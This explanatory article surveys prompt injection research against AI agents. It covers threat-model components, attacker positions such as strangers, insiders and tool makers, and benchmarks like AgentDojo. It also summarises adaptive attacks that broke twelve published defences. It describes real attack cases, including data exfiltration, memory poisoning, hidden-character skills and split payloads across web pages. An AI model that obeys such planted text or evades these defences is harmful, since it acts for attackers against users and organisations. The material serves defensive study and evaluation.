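# Threat models and disclosure norms in research on prompt injection and AI agent misuse

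## What prompt injection is and what a threat model states

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT. The attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows that text instead of the instructions from its developer or user. An attack on a plain chatbot often produces just a strange answer. An attack on an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as email, a browser or a command shell, can delete a folder or send a confidential file to a stranger. Researchers have been publishing these attacks since 2022, often with a success rate. Those rates are hard to interpret without a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and can access, how much effort they may use and what defends the target. When an attack works on a real product, the researchers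 also have to decide whom to tell and when to publish, starting from the disclosure norms of ordinary software security.

### How an agent works

In an invented example, a small firm gives its bookkeeper an AI email assistant. The assistant can read incoming mail and attached invoices, look up suppliers in the firm's records, send messages and start payments. The bookkeeper asks it to go through the new invoices and list what is due this week.

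*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into six steps. The bookkeeper's assistant would go through them roughly as follows. It receives a system prompt, in which the developer sets out its job, and the bookkeeper's request. It may retrieve background material from a database. It may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and its parameters, here the mail tool and a date. The harness (the software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and applies permissions) executes the call. The mail is added to the model's context as text, and the loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another call.

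Once the model receives the mail, its input includes text written by someone outside the firm. Wang and colleagues classify developer and user prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval databases and training data as partially trusted. But prompts, retrieved material and tool results share a single context, with only separators between them.

Developers rely heavily on those separators. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers wrap each piece of text in a tag for its role and how the roles are ranked. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal states to detect which role a model assigns to a stretch of text, and found that style counted for more than the tag. Text that sounded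 like a user registered as user text even inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most. This last result is a correlation, and the classifiers require access to the model's internals, but it is still decent evidence that the tags are a weak barrier.

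### From SQL injection to planted web pages

The term "prompt injection" is older than most AI agents. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. The next day Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named this prompt injection after SQL injection, a classic attack on websites. In SQL injection, a site inserts a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor enters text that the database runs as a command. Developers were building GPT-3 products in the same way, by adding the user's text to a prewritten prompt. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and Twitter users soon had it posting whatever they liked.

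SQL injection can be fixed with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar for language models, but in an April 2023 update he wrote that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further in the Centre's December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that the comparison is itself dangerous because it suggests that such a fix is coming. He points out that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and, unlike a database, does not distinguish commands from data. He would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges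 can trick into using them.

In a blog post that month, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI similarly called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". As a vendor, OpenAI has some interest in lowering expectations, but the British agency does not sell agents. Both claim that nobody can promise to stop every attack, though neither claims that every attack works. This is why so much of the research measures how often attacks succeed and under what conditions.

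In the 2022 examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker's text is in content the model retrieves, which they called indirect prompt injection. They tested it on mock applications built on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email, an address book and memory, all of which returned content the researchers had prepared. In one test, an incoming message caused the assistant to forward the same message to the user's contacts. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, through a browser sidebar that could read the open page. The page was a local file with the instructions in comments that a browser does not display, and Bing Chat then persuaded the user to give a name and follow a link.

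Greshake and colleagues showed that the channel exists but reported no success rates, leaving the question of how often it works to later studies. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, was much less effective in larger programs. Many others have since taken up the question, and 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025 concern indirect injection.

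### Who attacks whom

The invoice assistant can go wrong in three ways that are easy to run together.

Suppose a stranger sends a firm an invoice with instructions buried in it, and the firm's AI assistant starts a payment to the stranger's account. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also describes the attacker as someone other than the user or the AI. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack in terms of authority: the outside source has no legitimate right to direct the system.

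A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it break its developer's rules. For example, a bookkeeper might word a request that the developer has prohibited so that the assistant goes along with it anyway.

In misuse, the bookkeeper uses the assistant to harm other people, for example by sending fake invoices to a few hundred companies. This may require a jailbreak, or the model may simply do as the user asks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts misuse in a separate class, called "abuse", in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. SC Media gives phishing emails and malware as examples of this class.

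The literature does not consistently distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines a trusted prompt with untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the model's own safety filters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison said NIST was wrong to classify jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection. Ye and colleagues take a middle position, counting a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text poses as a higher-ranking input, such as a system prompt. Wang and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for malicious input from the user, a category that includes 17 of their 37 attack papers. A "prompt injection" success rate may therefore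 describe attacks by a chatbot's own users.

The distinction matters because the cases call for different defences. Asking the bookkeeper to approve each payment can protect against a stranger's invoice, because the bookkeeper wants to stop the forbidden payment. It offers no protection when the bookkeeper wants that payment to go through.

### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a researcher announces that the invoice assistant can be hijacked. This could mean either of the situations below, or any mixture of them.

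| Part | One possible meaning | Another possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An odd sentence in the assistant's summary | Money in the attacker's account |
| Channel | Text that the tester puts directly into the assistant's context | An invoice from an outside email address |
| Knowledge | The model's parameters and the full system prompt | The product's public help page |
| Budget | Thousands of tries on a private copy | One email |
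| Defences | None; payment approval is off | The product as customers use it |
| Success criterion | The attack works in at least one try | The payment clears in most tries |

A graduate student might carry out the attack in the left column in an afternoon, while the attack in the right column is a crime. Until the researcher fills in all six rows, the announcement has no definite meaning, and nobody can check it or compare it with other announcements.

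*CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on a defence, assumes the attacker controls only content that reaches the model through tool results. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the tool descriptions, and cannot run code on the servers. The paper also ranks the attacker's goals by severity. The worst is a call to a tool of the attacker's choosing, which for the invoice assistant could be a payment that nobody requested. Next is a legitimate call with one value changed, such as a real payment with the wrong account number. *CounterSteer* also tracks cases where the injected text leaks into a call the attacker did not target, but does not count these as compromises. A paper that did count them would report a higher attack success rate for the same behaviour.

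OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the two ends of the channel as a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the invoice assistant, the source is incoming mail, and the sinks are sending messages and starting payments. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, applies an idea of Willison's to data theft: the thief needs an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. The invoice assistant has all three. Payment fraud doesn't require all three, because a false invoice can cause harm even if the agent has no access to private data.

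Planted text works only if an agent reads it. The attacker in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) can place content in a resource but cannot control whether or when an agent opens it. An experiment that starts with a poisoned invoice already in the agent's context assumes this step has succeeded, so its success rate excludes poisoned invoices that no agent reads.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that specifies most parts of a threat model. The security company Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents working on coding and personal tasks. In each record, it chose a place for the injection that arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. It then replayed the record from that point on the model under test, with an injection written by an automated attacker. An attack succeeded if the model accomplished the assigned objective,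 which had to fit within one turn. Allowing unlimited length favours the attacker, since a payment reference on an invoice has room for only a few words, but the one-turn rule excludes slower attacks. The report warns against using the results to compare models, partly because the automated attacker had trained against Claude models. An attacker's training belongs under knowledge and budget in a threat model, as does whether the attack is adaptive, meaning adjusted to the particular defence under test.

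The user's request also affects whether an attack works. OpenAI describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for deep research through the day's emails for anything about a new employee process. The 50% figure applies to that request, and a user who asked ChatGPT only for the subject lines might have been in much less danger, or none.

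Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Context* that the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate instruction in another. For example, a document might contain a line asking for the completed report to be sent to a certain address. The agent should treat that line as content to describe if the user wants a summary, but follow it if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender also matters. A request for details of a company's stock market launch may be fine from a colleague but an attack from anyone else.

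In one of Chang and colleagues' cases, which resembles the bookkeeper example, an invoice carries an instruction that applies only if the user asks to pay it. A tester who only asks for summaries would record a failed attack and perhaps call the assistant safe, but a payment request later in the same session could trigger the instruction. Chang and colleagues sorted nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) along nine such dimensions and found that most covered only a small part of the range. Even combined, the benchmarks had no test for 13% of the pairings between categories. The exact figure depends on how they drew their categories, but their broader criticism doesn't depend on that choice. They argue that a low success rate on one benchmark reveals little about attacks of another type.

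### Disclosure, CVEs and advisories

Ordinary software has a routine for handling newly discovered flaws. Say a researcher discovers that a PDF reader will run an attacker's code when it opens a certain kind of file. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher reports this privately to the people who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time or a fix, so that attackers do not get a head start on users. The flaw receives a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability in one product, which scanners and security teams use to track it across thousands of machines. A CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10 and helps teams decide what to repair first. The vendor's public advisory tells users which versions have the flaw and how to respond, usually by installing an update.

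Prompt injection flaws can go through the same routine. EchoLeak, in which a single email caused Microsoft Copilot to send out a user's files, has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. But the routine has fit these flaws awkwardly from the start. Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, but called it a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already known that prompts could steer a language model. An advisory also normally points users to a version without the flaw. If David C is right, a vendor can close off a particular route like EchoLeak's but cannot offer a version free of prompt injection.

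## Who the attacker is and what they can write

The bookkeeper's assistant reads text from many people. Strangers, the firm's paper supplier and everyone else in the office can email it. The developers of its mail and payment tools wrote a short description of each tool, which the harness gives the model before the bookkeeper types anything. Any of these people could plant an instruction, but in different places, and a model that ignores it in one place may obey it in another.

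### The outsider in AgentDojo

The usual attacker in tests of agents is an outsider. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment that many later papers use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks between them. Each setting also has injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gave 629 pairs in the first version. In one banking pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to the attacker's own account.

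The attacker writes into placeholders in emails, files, web pages and other places that a third party could plausibly control. Debenedetti and colleagues also recorded which tool calls solve each user task, so that they could put the planted text where the agent would look. The simulated attacker is therefore an outsider whose text the agent always encounters, which would take very good luck in practice. Ordinary code then checks what changed in the simulated world, for example whether money moved. They chose code over a language model for this because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging the result.

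It matters how much of the agent's input the attacker controls. The attack succeeded in 92% of the Slack pairs against GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker there writes a large share of what the tools return. Knowing the names of the user and the model mattered much less. An attack that used both names correctly succeeded 47.7% of the time, against 45.8% for one that used neither, though guessing either name wrong cut success to about 23%.

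AgentDojo has grown since then. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at over 900, and Chang and colleagues labelled 949. Going by their breakdown, all of the growth is in the workspace setting, which went from 240 pairs to 560, so workspace results now count for more in an overall score. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, reports an overall attack success rate of 7.6% for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 27% in banking and 0.4% in the workspace, and the banking figure is the more relevant one for a payments assistant.

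### Insiders and tool makers

An insider can get past some defences that apply to the same message from an outsider. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, an assistant summarises an inbox, and the system treats mail from outside the organisation as untrusted and mail from colleagues as trusted. Rules that limit what untrusted text can cause therefore don't apply to a colleague's message. An outsider who gets into a colleague's mailbox, or alters a document that the firm trusts, is in the same position as an insider.

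A tool maker can write the tool's description, which neither of the other two attackers can normally reach. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They gave agents in AgentDojo an attacker-controlled tool and planted text in the tool's output in half of the runs and in its description in the other half. The text was byte-for-byte identical, and the user's task, the attacker's goal and the success check stayed the same.

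The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash 8.8% of the time when the text was in the tool's output and 74.6% of the time when it was in the tool's description. Against GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, the model that was safer against text in the output was more vulnerable to text in the description. A firm that chose its model from a ranking based on tool output could easily have chosen one more vulnerable to a malicious tool maker.

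These two models are extreme cases, though. For the median model, testing both places and taking the worse result raised the measured success rate by only 1.4 percentage points over testing tool output alone. The experiment also varies where the attacker writes more than who the attacker is, because the attacker controls the tool in both conditions. A stranger who sends an invoice usually controls only a few lines in the middle of a longer tool result.

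### What the attacker wants and knows about the task

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) sorts attackers' objectives into six groups: stealing data, inserting content, manipulating decisions or behaviour, denying service, compromising systems or tools, and getting around content rules. An attacker with a planted invoice could pursue several of these by trying to make the assistant send the firm's supplier list to an outside address, start a payment, or put a wrong total in the summary. If the assistant's memory lasts between sessions, the attacker might prefer to leave a rule there that sends them a copy of every future invoice.

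How realistic a threat model is depends partly on whether the attacker can guess what the user will ask for. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark from Amazon, the attacker is a legitimate participant such as a vendor, a buyer or a contributor to a software project. They plant their content once, before the agent starts, and only in a source that someone in their role normally controls. They can't watch the agent reason, intercept its tool calls or change anyone else's data. They know roughly what decisions people will use their content to make, but they haven't seen the user's request or the company's internal records.

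Such an attacker has little reason to introduce a new task and instead tampers with the one already under way. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer can support that figure without writing anything that looks like a command, for instance by inventing a refund policy or falsely claiming that the system cannot process a smaller amount.

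But people often lie in disputes, so the benchmark uses authority to separate injections from ordinary lies. The buyer has no right to set the refund, so content planted to set it is an injection. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation, not an injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

Across five models and 90 such cases, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence. Restricting which tools the agent may call lowered the rate only to 15.4%, because the agent needed the refund tool anyway. The benchmark pairs each attack with a user task that involves the decision the attacker had in mind, so both rates assume such a task.

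### Nine properties of an injection

Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft's Security Response Center, classify injections by nine properties, each with two categories. They included a property only if changing it changes what a defence must observe, where it must intervene or what it must assume. They label the planted text together with the user's task and the system around it. Labels that concern effects describe what the attacker intends, so they still apply when an attack fails.

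| Property | Categories | Why it matters for a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | Limits on untrusted text do not cover a trusted source |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | A filter that checks each input separately can miss an attack split between two pages |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | A person who reviews the source can't reject what the screen does not show |
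| Interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation | A reviewer or a small detector may not understand an encoding that the agent understands |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | A defence that tries the agent on a substitute task may never meet the condition |
| Agent state | No lasting change, or a change to memory, settings or skills | Deleting the planted text leaves the stored rule in place |
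| Topic | Off-topic or on-topic | A fixed plan blocks unrelated actions, but an on-topic attack resembles the material the user asked about |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | A check on tool names passes a payment to the wrong account |
| Original task | Disrupts it or preserves it | A correct answer for the user does not rule out a side effect |

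Some of these properties interact. A rule that enters the agent's memory from an untrusted invoice can return in a later session labeled as trusted guidance. An attack that changes only content and preserves the user's task can evade two checks. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a report to a supervisor, the attack can make the agent add the attacker as a second recipient. The agent still sends one email, as planned, and the supervisor still receives the report.

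Chang and colleagues applied the labels to six attacks that other researchers had demonstrated on real systems.

- In an attack on GitHub's connector for agents, text in a public issue led the agent to copy information from private repositories into a public pull request while it worked on the issue. Chang and colleagues label this on-topic and task-preserving.
- A poisoned copy of a security "skill" (a file of instructions that a user installs for the agent) contained characters that are invisible on screen and led Claude to run a command. It is the only one of the six that arrived from a trusted source, and the only hidden one.
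- A spreadsheet cell targeted a command-line assistant, and took effect only when the user asked about a particular customer. The model merely printed text, which the Mac's terminal program then turned into a network request containing data from other rows.
- A PDF with setup instructions got Claude to run a destructive command in encoded form after it had refused the plain version.
- A document about Albert Einstein led Microsoft 365 Copilot to ask whether its summary had been helpful. Either answer caused it to store a malicious instruction in memory, which influenced later conversations.
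- Two web pages each held half of an attack on Devin, a coding agent. The first got it to serve its files locally, and the second got it to open that server to the internet.

No two of the six have the same set of labels, which is less surprising given that Chang and colleagues chose the cases for their variety. Still, a defence that handles the GitHub attack could easily fail on the Copilot one, which causes harm in a later conversation where the Einstein document may not appear.

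### What nine benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues sorted nine benchmarks in the same way and found that most attacks were visible, readable, and unconditional, came in a single payload, and made no lasting change to the agent. The less common categories come mainly from benchmarks built to study them, such as StepJack for split attacks and Trojan Hippo for conditional attacks through memory. Even a large benchmark can lack variety. LLMail-Inject, from a public competition, contains 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant, but they all belong to four scenarios.

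The 13% figure for untested combinations comes from counting pairs of properties. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair allows four combinations of categories, which makes 144. The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of these. Most of the missing combinations pair two of the less common categories, and 15 of the 36 combinations of that kind (42%) are untested. The count is lenient because a combination counts as covered if it appears in just one benchmark. It also considers only pairs, whereas the Einstein attack combined two of the less common categories with a particular mix of the other seven properties.

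To find out whether the gaps hide anything, Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace with a randomly chosen attack, then had a language model rewrite the cases so that every attack was conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. On GPT-5.6-Luna, a cheap recent OpenAI model, none of the original attacks succeeded, but seven of the rewritten ones (17.5%) did. MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the real user task, let through eight. CaMeL, an information-flow defence, let through only one, but with it the agent completed just 27.5% of the users' tasks. On two older models, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 25% (Llama 3.3 70B) and from 0% to 45% (GPT-4o mini).

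The experiment is small, and Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly for its perfect score on the original cases. They don't claim that the three properties caused the increase, because the rewriting could also change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success. But seven cases are enough to show that a developer who had seen only the original result would have misjudged this model.

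### Attackers who can write anywhere

The outsider in AgentDojo can write in selected places, and the vendor in *Beyond Instruction Override* can write in their own. Other papers give the attacker more access. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) lets the attacker write or influence retrieved documents and tool results in general. Only the system prompt, the defence and the scoring code are out of reach, and the user's request is harmless. This threat model is easy to state and implement, but it doesn't specify who could have this access. A stranger can send an invoice but would struggle to change what the firm's own database returns.

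In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues object to papers that let the attacker modify the environment at will, such as a 2025 paper on the detector DataSentinel. They argue that this assumption overstates what attackers can do, so the results don't show how an agent would fare in the real world. But they concede that it helps to validate a defence. The logic is that a defence that stops someone who can write anywhere should also stop someone who can write only in an invoice. Their own training data follow this logic, as they planted instructions at random at the start, middle or end of tool results without considering who could have written there.

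So a low success rate against an attacker who can write anywhere is evidence that the defence works, but a high one is weak evidence of the danger from a stranger. Even a low rate has limited meaning, because "anywhere" usually means anywhere in the content the agent retrieves. Sakib and colleagues found that some defences that work well there, such as repeating the user's request after each tool result, leave agents much more exposed to planted text in tool descriptions. The attacker's goal also matters, because a test in which the attacker can write in every document but always asks for an unrelated action doesn't show whether the agent would accept the buyer's $1,074.99.

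*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey by a different Wang and colleagues, classifies 37 papers by the kind of attack they study. Of these, 17 cover direct injection and 20 cover indirect injection. Nine assume white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's parameters or internal states, and 28 assume black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe results. The attacker wants to corrupt what the system does in 30 papers, steal data in 4, and make the system unavailable in 2, which leaves one paper unaccounted for. The survey also names the supply chain (poisoned training data or retrieval databases) as a third way in, but the direct and indirect categories already include all 37 papers, so any supply-chain attacks must be among them.

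According to the survey, 27 of the 37 papers use invisible payloads, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues' finding that benchmark attacks are mostly visible. Much of the discrepancy comes from the survey's definition of "invisible", which includes machine-optimised gibberish that anyone looking at the page would see, as well as text that blends into a long document.

These counts describe what academics chose to publish up to October 2025, and real attackers may have other priorities. Only 4 of the 37 papers are about stealing data, but at least three of Chang and colleagues' six demonstrations on real systems (GitHub, the spreadsheet and Devin) exposed private data.

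### The invoice assistant's attackers

For the invoice assistant, the attacker's position could be any of these.

| Attacker | What they can write | What they know about the request | A goal within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | One email and its attachments | That somebody at the firm probably handles invoices | A payment that nobody asked for |
| The paper company | Its own invoices, which the firm expects | That someone will ask for the amount and the due date | A higher total or a different account number in a payment the firm means to make |
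| A colleague | Internal mail, and perhaps the supplier records | The bookkeeper's routine | A false account number in the records |
| The maker of the payment tool | The tool's description and everything it returns | Nothing about any one request, but the text is there in every session | A copy of the details of every payment |

A row in this table is still too vague to test. Bazinska and colleagues, several of whom work at the security company Lakera, propose a compact notation for the missing details, which they call a threat snapshot. It records the agent's state just before one call to the model. This is possible because the model keeps nothing between calls and receives everything it needs in its context, *C*. The snapshot contains a rule for inserting the attacker's text, *a*, into *C* to produce a poisoned context, *C\**, and a rule for scoring the model's output on *C\** from 0 to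 1 by how close it comes to what the attacker wanted. It also describes the agent, the point it has reached, the attacker's objective and whether the attack is direct (from the user) or indirect.

In Bazinska and colleagues' worked example, a coding assistant is about to write code after loading a file of project rules, which the attacker has poisoned so that the assistant will add a malicious software package. The insertion rule puts the attack only in the rules file, and the score depends on whether the package turns up in the code or in the assistant's plans. They wrote ten scenarios like this at three levels of difficulty, collected 194,331 different attacks through an online game, and used them to compare 34 models. The notation represents an attack that needs several steps as a chain of snapshots. It leaves out everything around the model call, including whether the agent would ever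 have opened the file and whether the harness would have blocked the result.

In one possible snapshot for the stranger, the assistant can read mail, look up suppliers, send messages and start payments. It has just fetched the week's invoices and is about to list what is due, so *C* contains the system prompt, the bookkeeper's request and the text of the invoices. The attack is indirect and aims at a payment. The insertion rule allows text only in the notes field of one invoice from an outside address. The score is 1 if the model's next output is a call to the payment tool with the stranger's account number, and 0 otherwise.

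For the paper company, the insertion point moves to an invoice the firm was expecting. The score is 1 if the list shows the wrong account number, and the bookkeeper may then pay the invoice by hand. The same list would score 0 under the stranger's snapshot.

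## What the attacker knows and how many attempts they get

The stranger's snapshot for the invoice assistant specifies where the planted text goes and what counts as success, but not how the stranger came up with the words. They might have written one version and sent it, or they might have subscribed to the same assistant, tried 800 versions on their own account and sent the one that worked best. The target receives a single invoice in either case, but the stranger is much more likely to get paid after testing.

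### Three levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen output, such as the probability that the model calls a payment tool. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, has white-box access to it.

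With black-box access and output scores, the attacker can send any input and see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. These scores reveal near misses. If one version of the invoice raises the probability of a payment call from 0.1% to 2%, the attacker knows which version to work on, even though the assistant paid nobody either time.

An attacker with text-only black-box access sees only what the model writes. Customers of commercial assistants usually have this kind of access.

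Attackers also differ in how much they know about the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, treats this separately from access to the model. Its "single-task" attacker knows the exact request and details such as file names. Its "task-universal" attacker prepares one text that should work for many possible requests, which is closer to the situation of a stranger. On 80 task pairs from AgentDojo, the extra knowledge hardly mattered. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best single-task attack succeeded 44.6% of the time and the best universal one 45.2%.

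White-box access didn't help much in experiments by Hofer and colleagues. They compared GCG, a white-box method that uses gradients to swap individual tokens in the planted text, with TAP, a black-box method in which another language model writes attempts and revises them after seeing the replies. Against Qwen3-4B, the universal version of GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for TAP. When they replaced the gradients with random choices in two of the four AgentDojo settings, the success rate rose from about 25% to about 33%. They gave GCG a modest computing budget, so gradients might work better for an attacker with more computing. Still, a white-box attack in a paper isn't necessarily stronger than a black-box one.

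An attacker with white-box access to one model can't count on the resulting attacks working on another. Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. On a larger Qwen model, 25% to 36% succeeded, while on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fewer than 2% did.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle, from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article on military cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. Sooner or later, one of the thousands of soldiers who use a cipher will talk or lose the manual, and an army can't replace a cipher as easily as it can change a key.

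Many customers may use the same filter to defend their AI agents, and researchers often publish the code of their defences. Hofer and colleagues therefore assume that even a black-box attacker knows the agent's tools, prompt templates and tool-calling conventions.

Nasr and colleagues tested how much secrecy helps MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. MELON raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The attacker isn't supposed to know the dummy request. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation. Secrecy helped a little, but not enough for a firm to rely on it.

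Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how much computation it takes to break. They accept that some security rests on computational limits, since nobody has enough computing power to break a good cipher by brute force. But they don't count a defence as secure in that sense if an attacker can beat it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

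Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the defence, which makes it important to distinguish static from adaptive attacks. A static attack is chosen without knowledge of the defence, often from an older paper. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it gets through. Researchers had the same debate about image classifiers years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and got around seven of them. Some of these defences had seemed robust only because they made gradients useless to the standard attacks, and adjusted attacks got past them.

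### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive tests of 12 defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

The defences fall into four groups. Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised instruction against harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user.

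All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the promising ones and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, rewarding it for candidates that come closer to success.
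- Search attacks have one language model rewrite earlier candidates while another grades the results from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers read the agent's responses and use their own judgement.

For each defence, they ran only those of the four attacks they thought most likely to work. They used gradients only against RPO.

| Defence | What the attacker had to achieve | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
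| Spotlighting | A harmful action in AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | A harmful action in AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| RPO | An answer to a harmful request | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | An answer to a harmful request | 100% |
| StruQ | A fixed phrase in the model's output | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | A harmful action in AgentDojo | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | A harmful action in AgentDojo | 94% |
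| PromptGuard | A harmful action in AgentDojo | 99% |
| Model Armor | A harmful action in AgentDojo | 90% |
| PIGuard | A harmful action in AgentDojo | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A switch from one text-sorting task to another | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | A harmful action in AgentDojo | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to compare defences. The tests in the middle column differ in difficulty. Getting a model to print a phrase is much easier than getting an agent to call the right tool with the right details, so StruQ's 100% doesn't mean it is worse than MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues largely followed the test in each defence's original paper, which makes the before-and-after comparison for each defence fairer but makes it harder to compare defences fairly with each other.

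Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. An appendix breaks these results down by underlying model. In each cell below, the first figure is for AgentDojo's standard static attack and the second is for the adaptive search.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
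|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |

The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time, which is already too often to call the defence secure. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Both rates are well below 95%, and Spotlighting seems to have helped. This seems to conflict with the statement by Nasr and colleagues that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

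GPT-5 Mini with no defence had a perfect score against the static attack, but an adaptive attacker broke it in three out of four cases.

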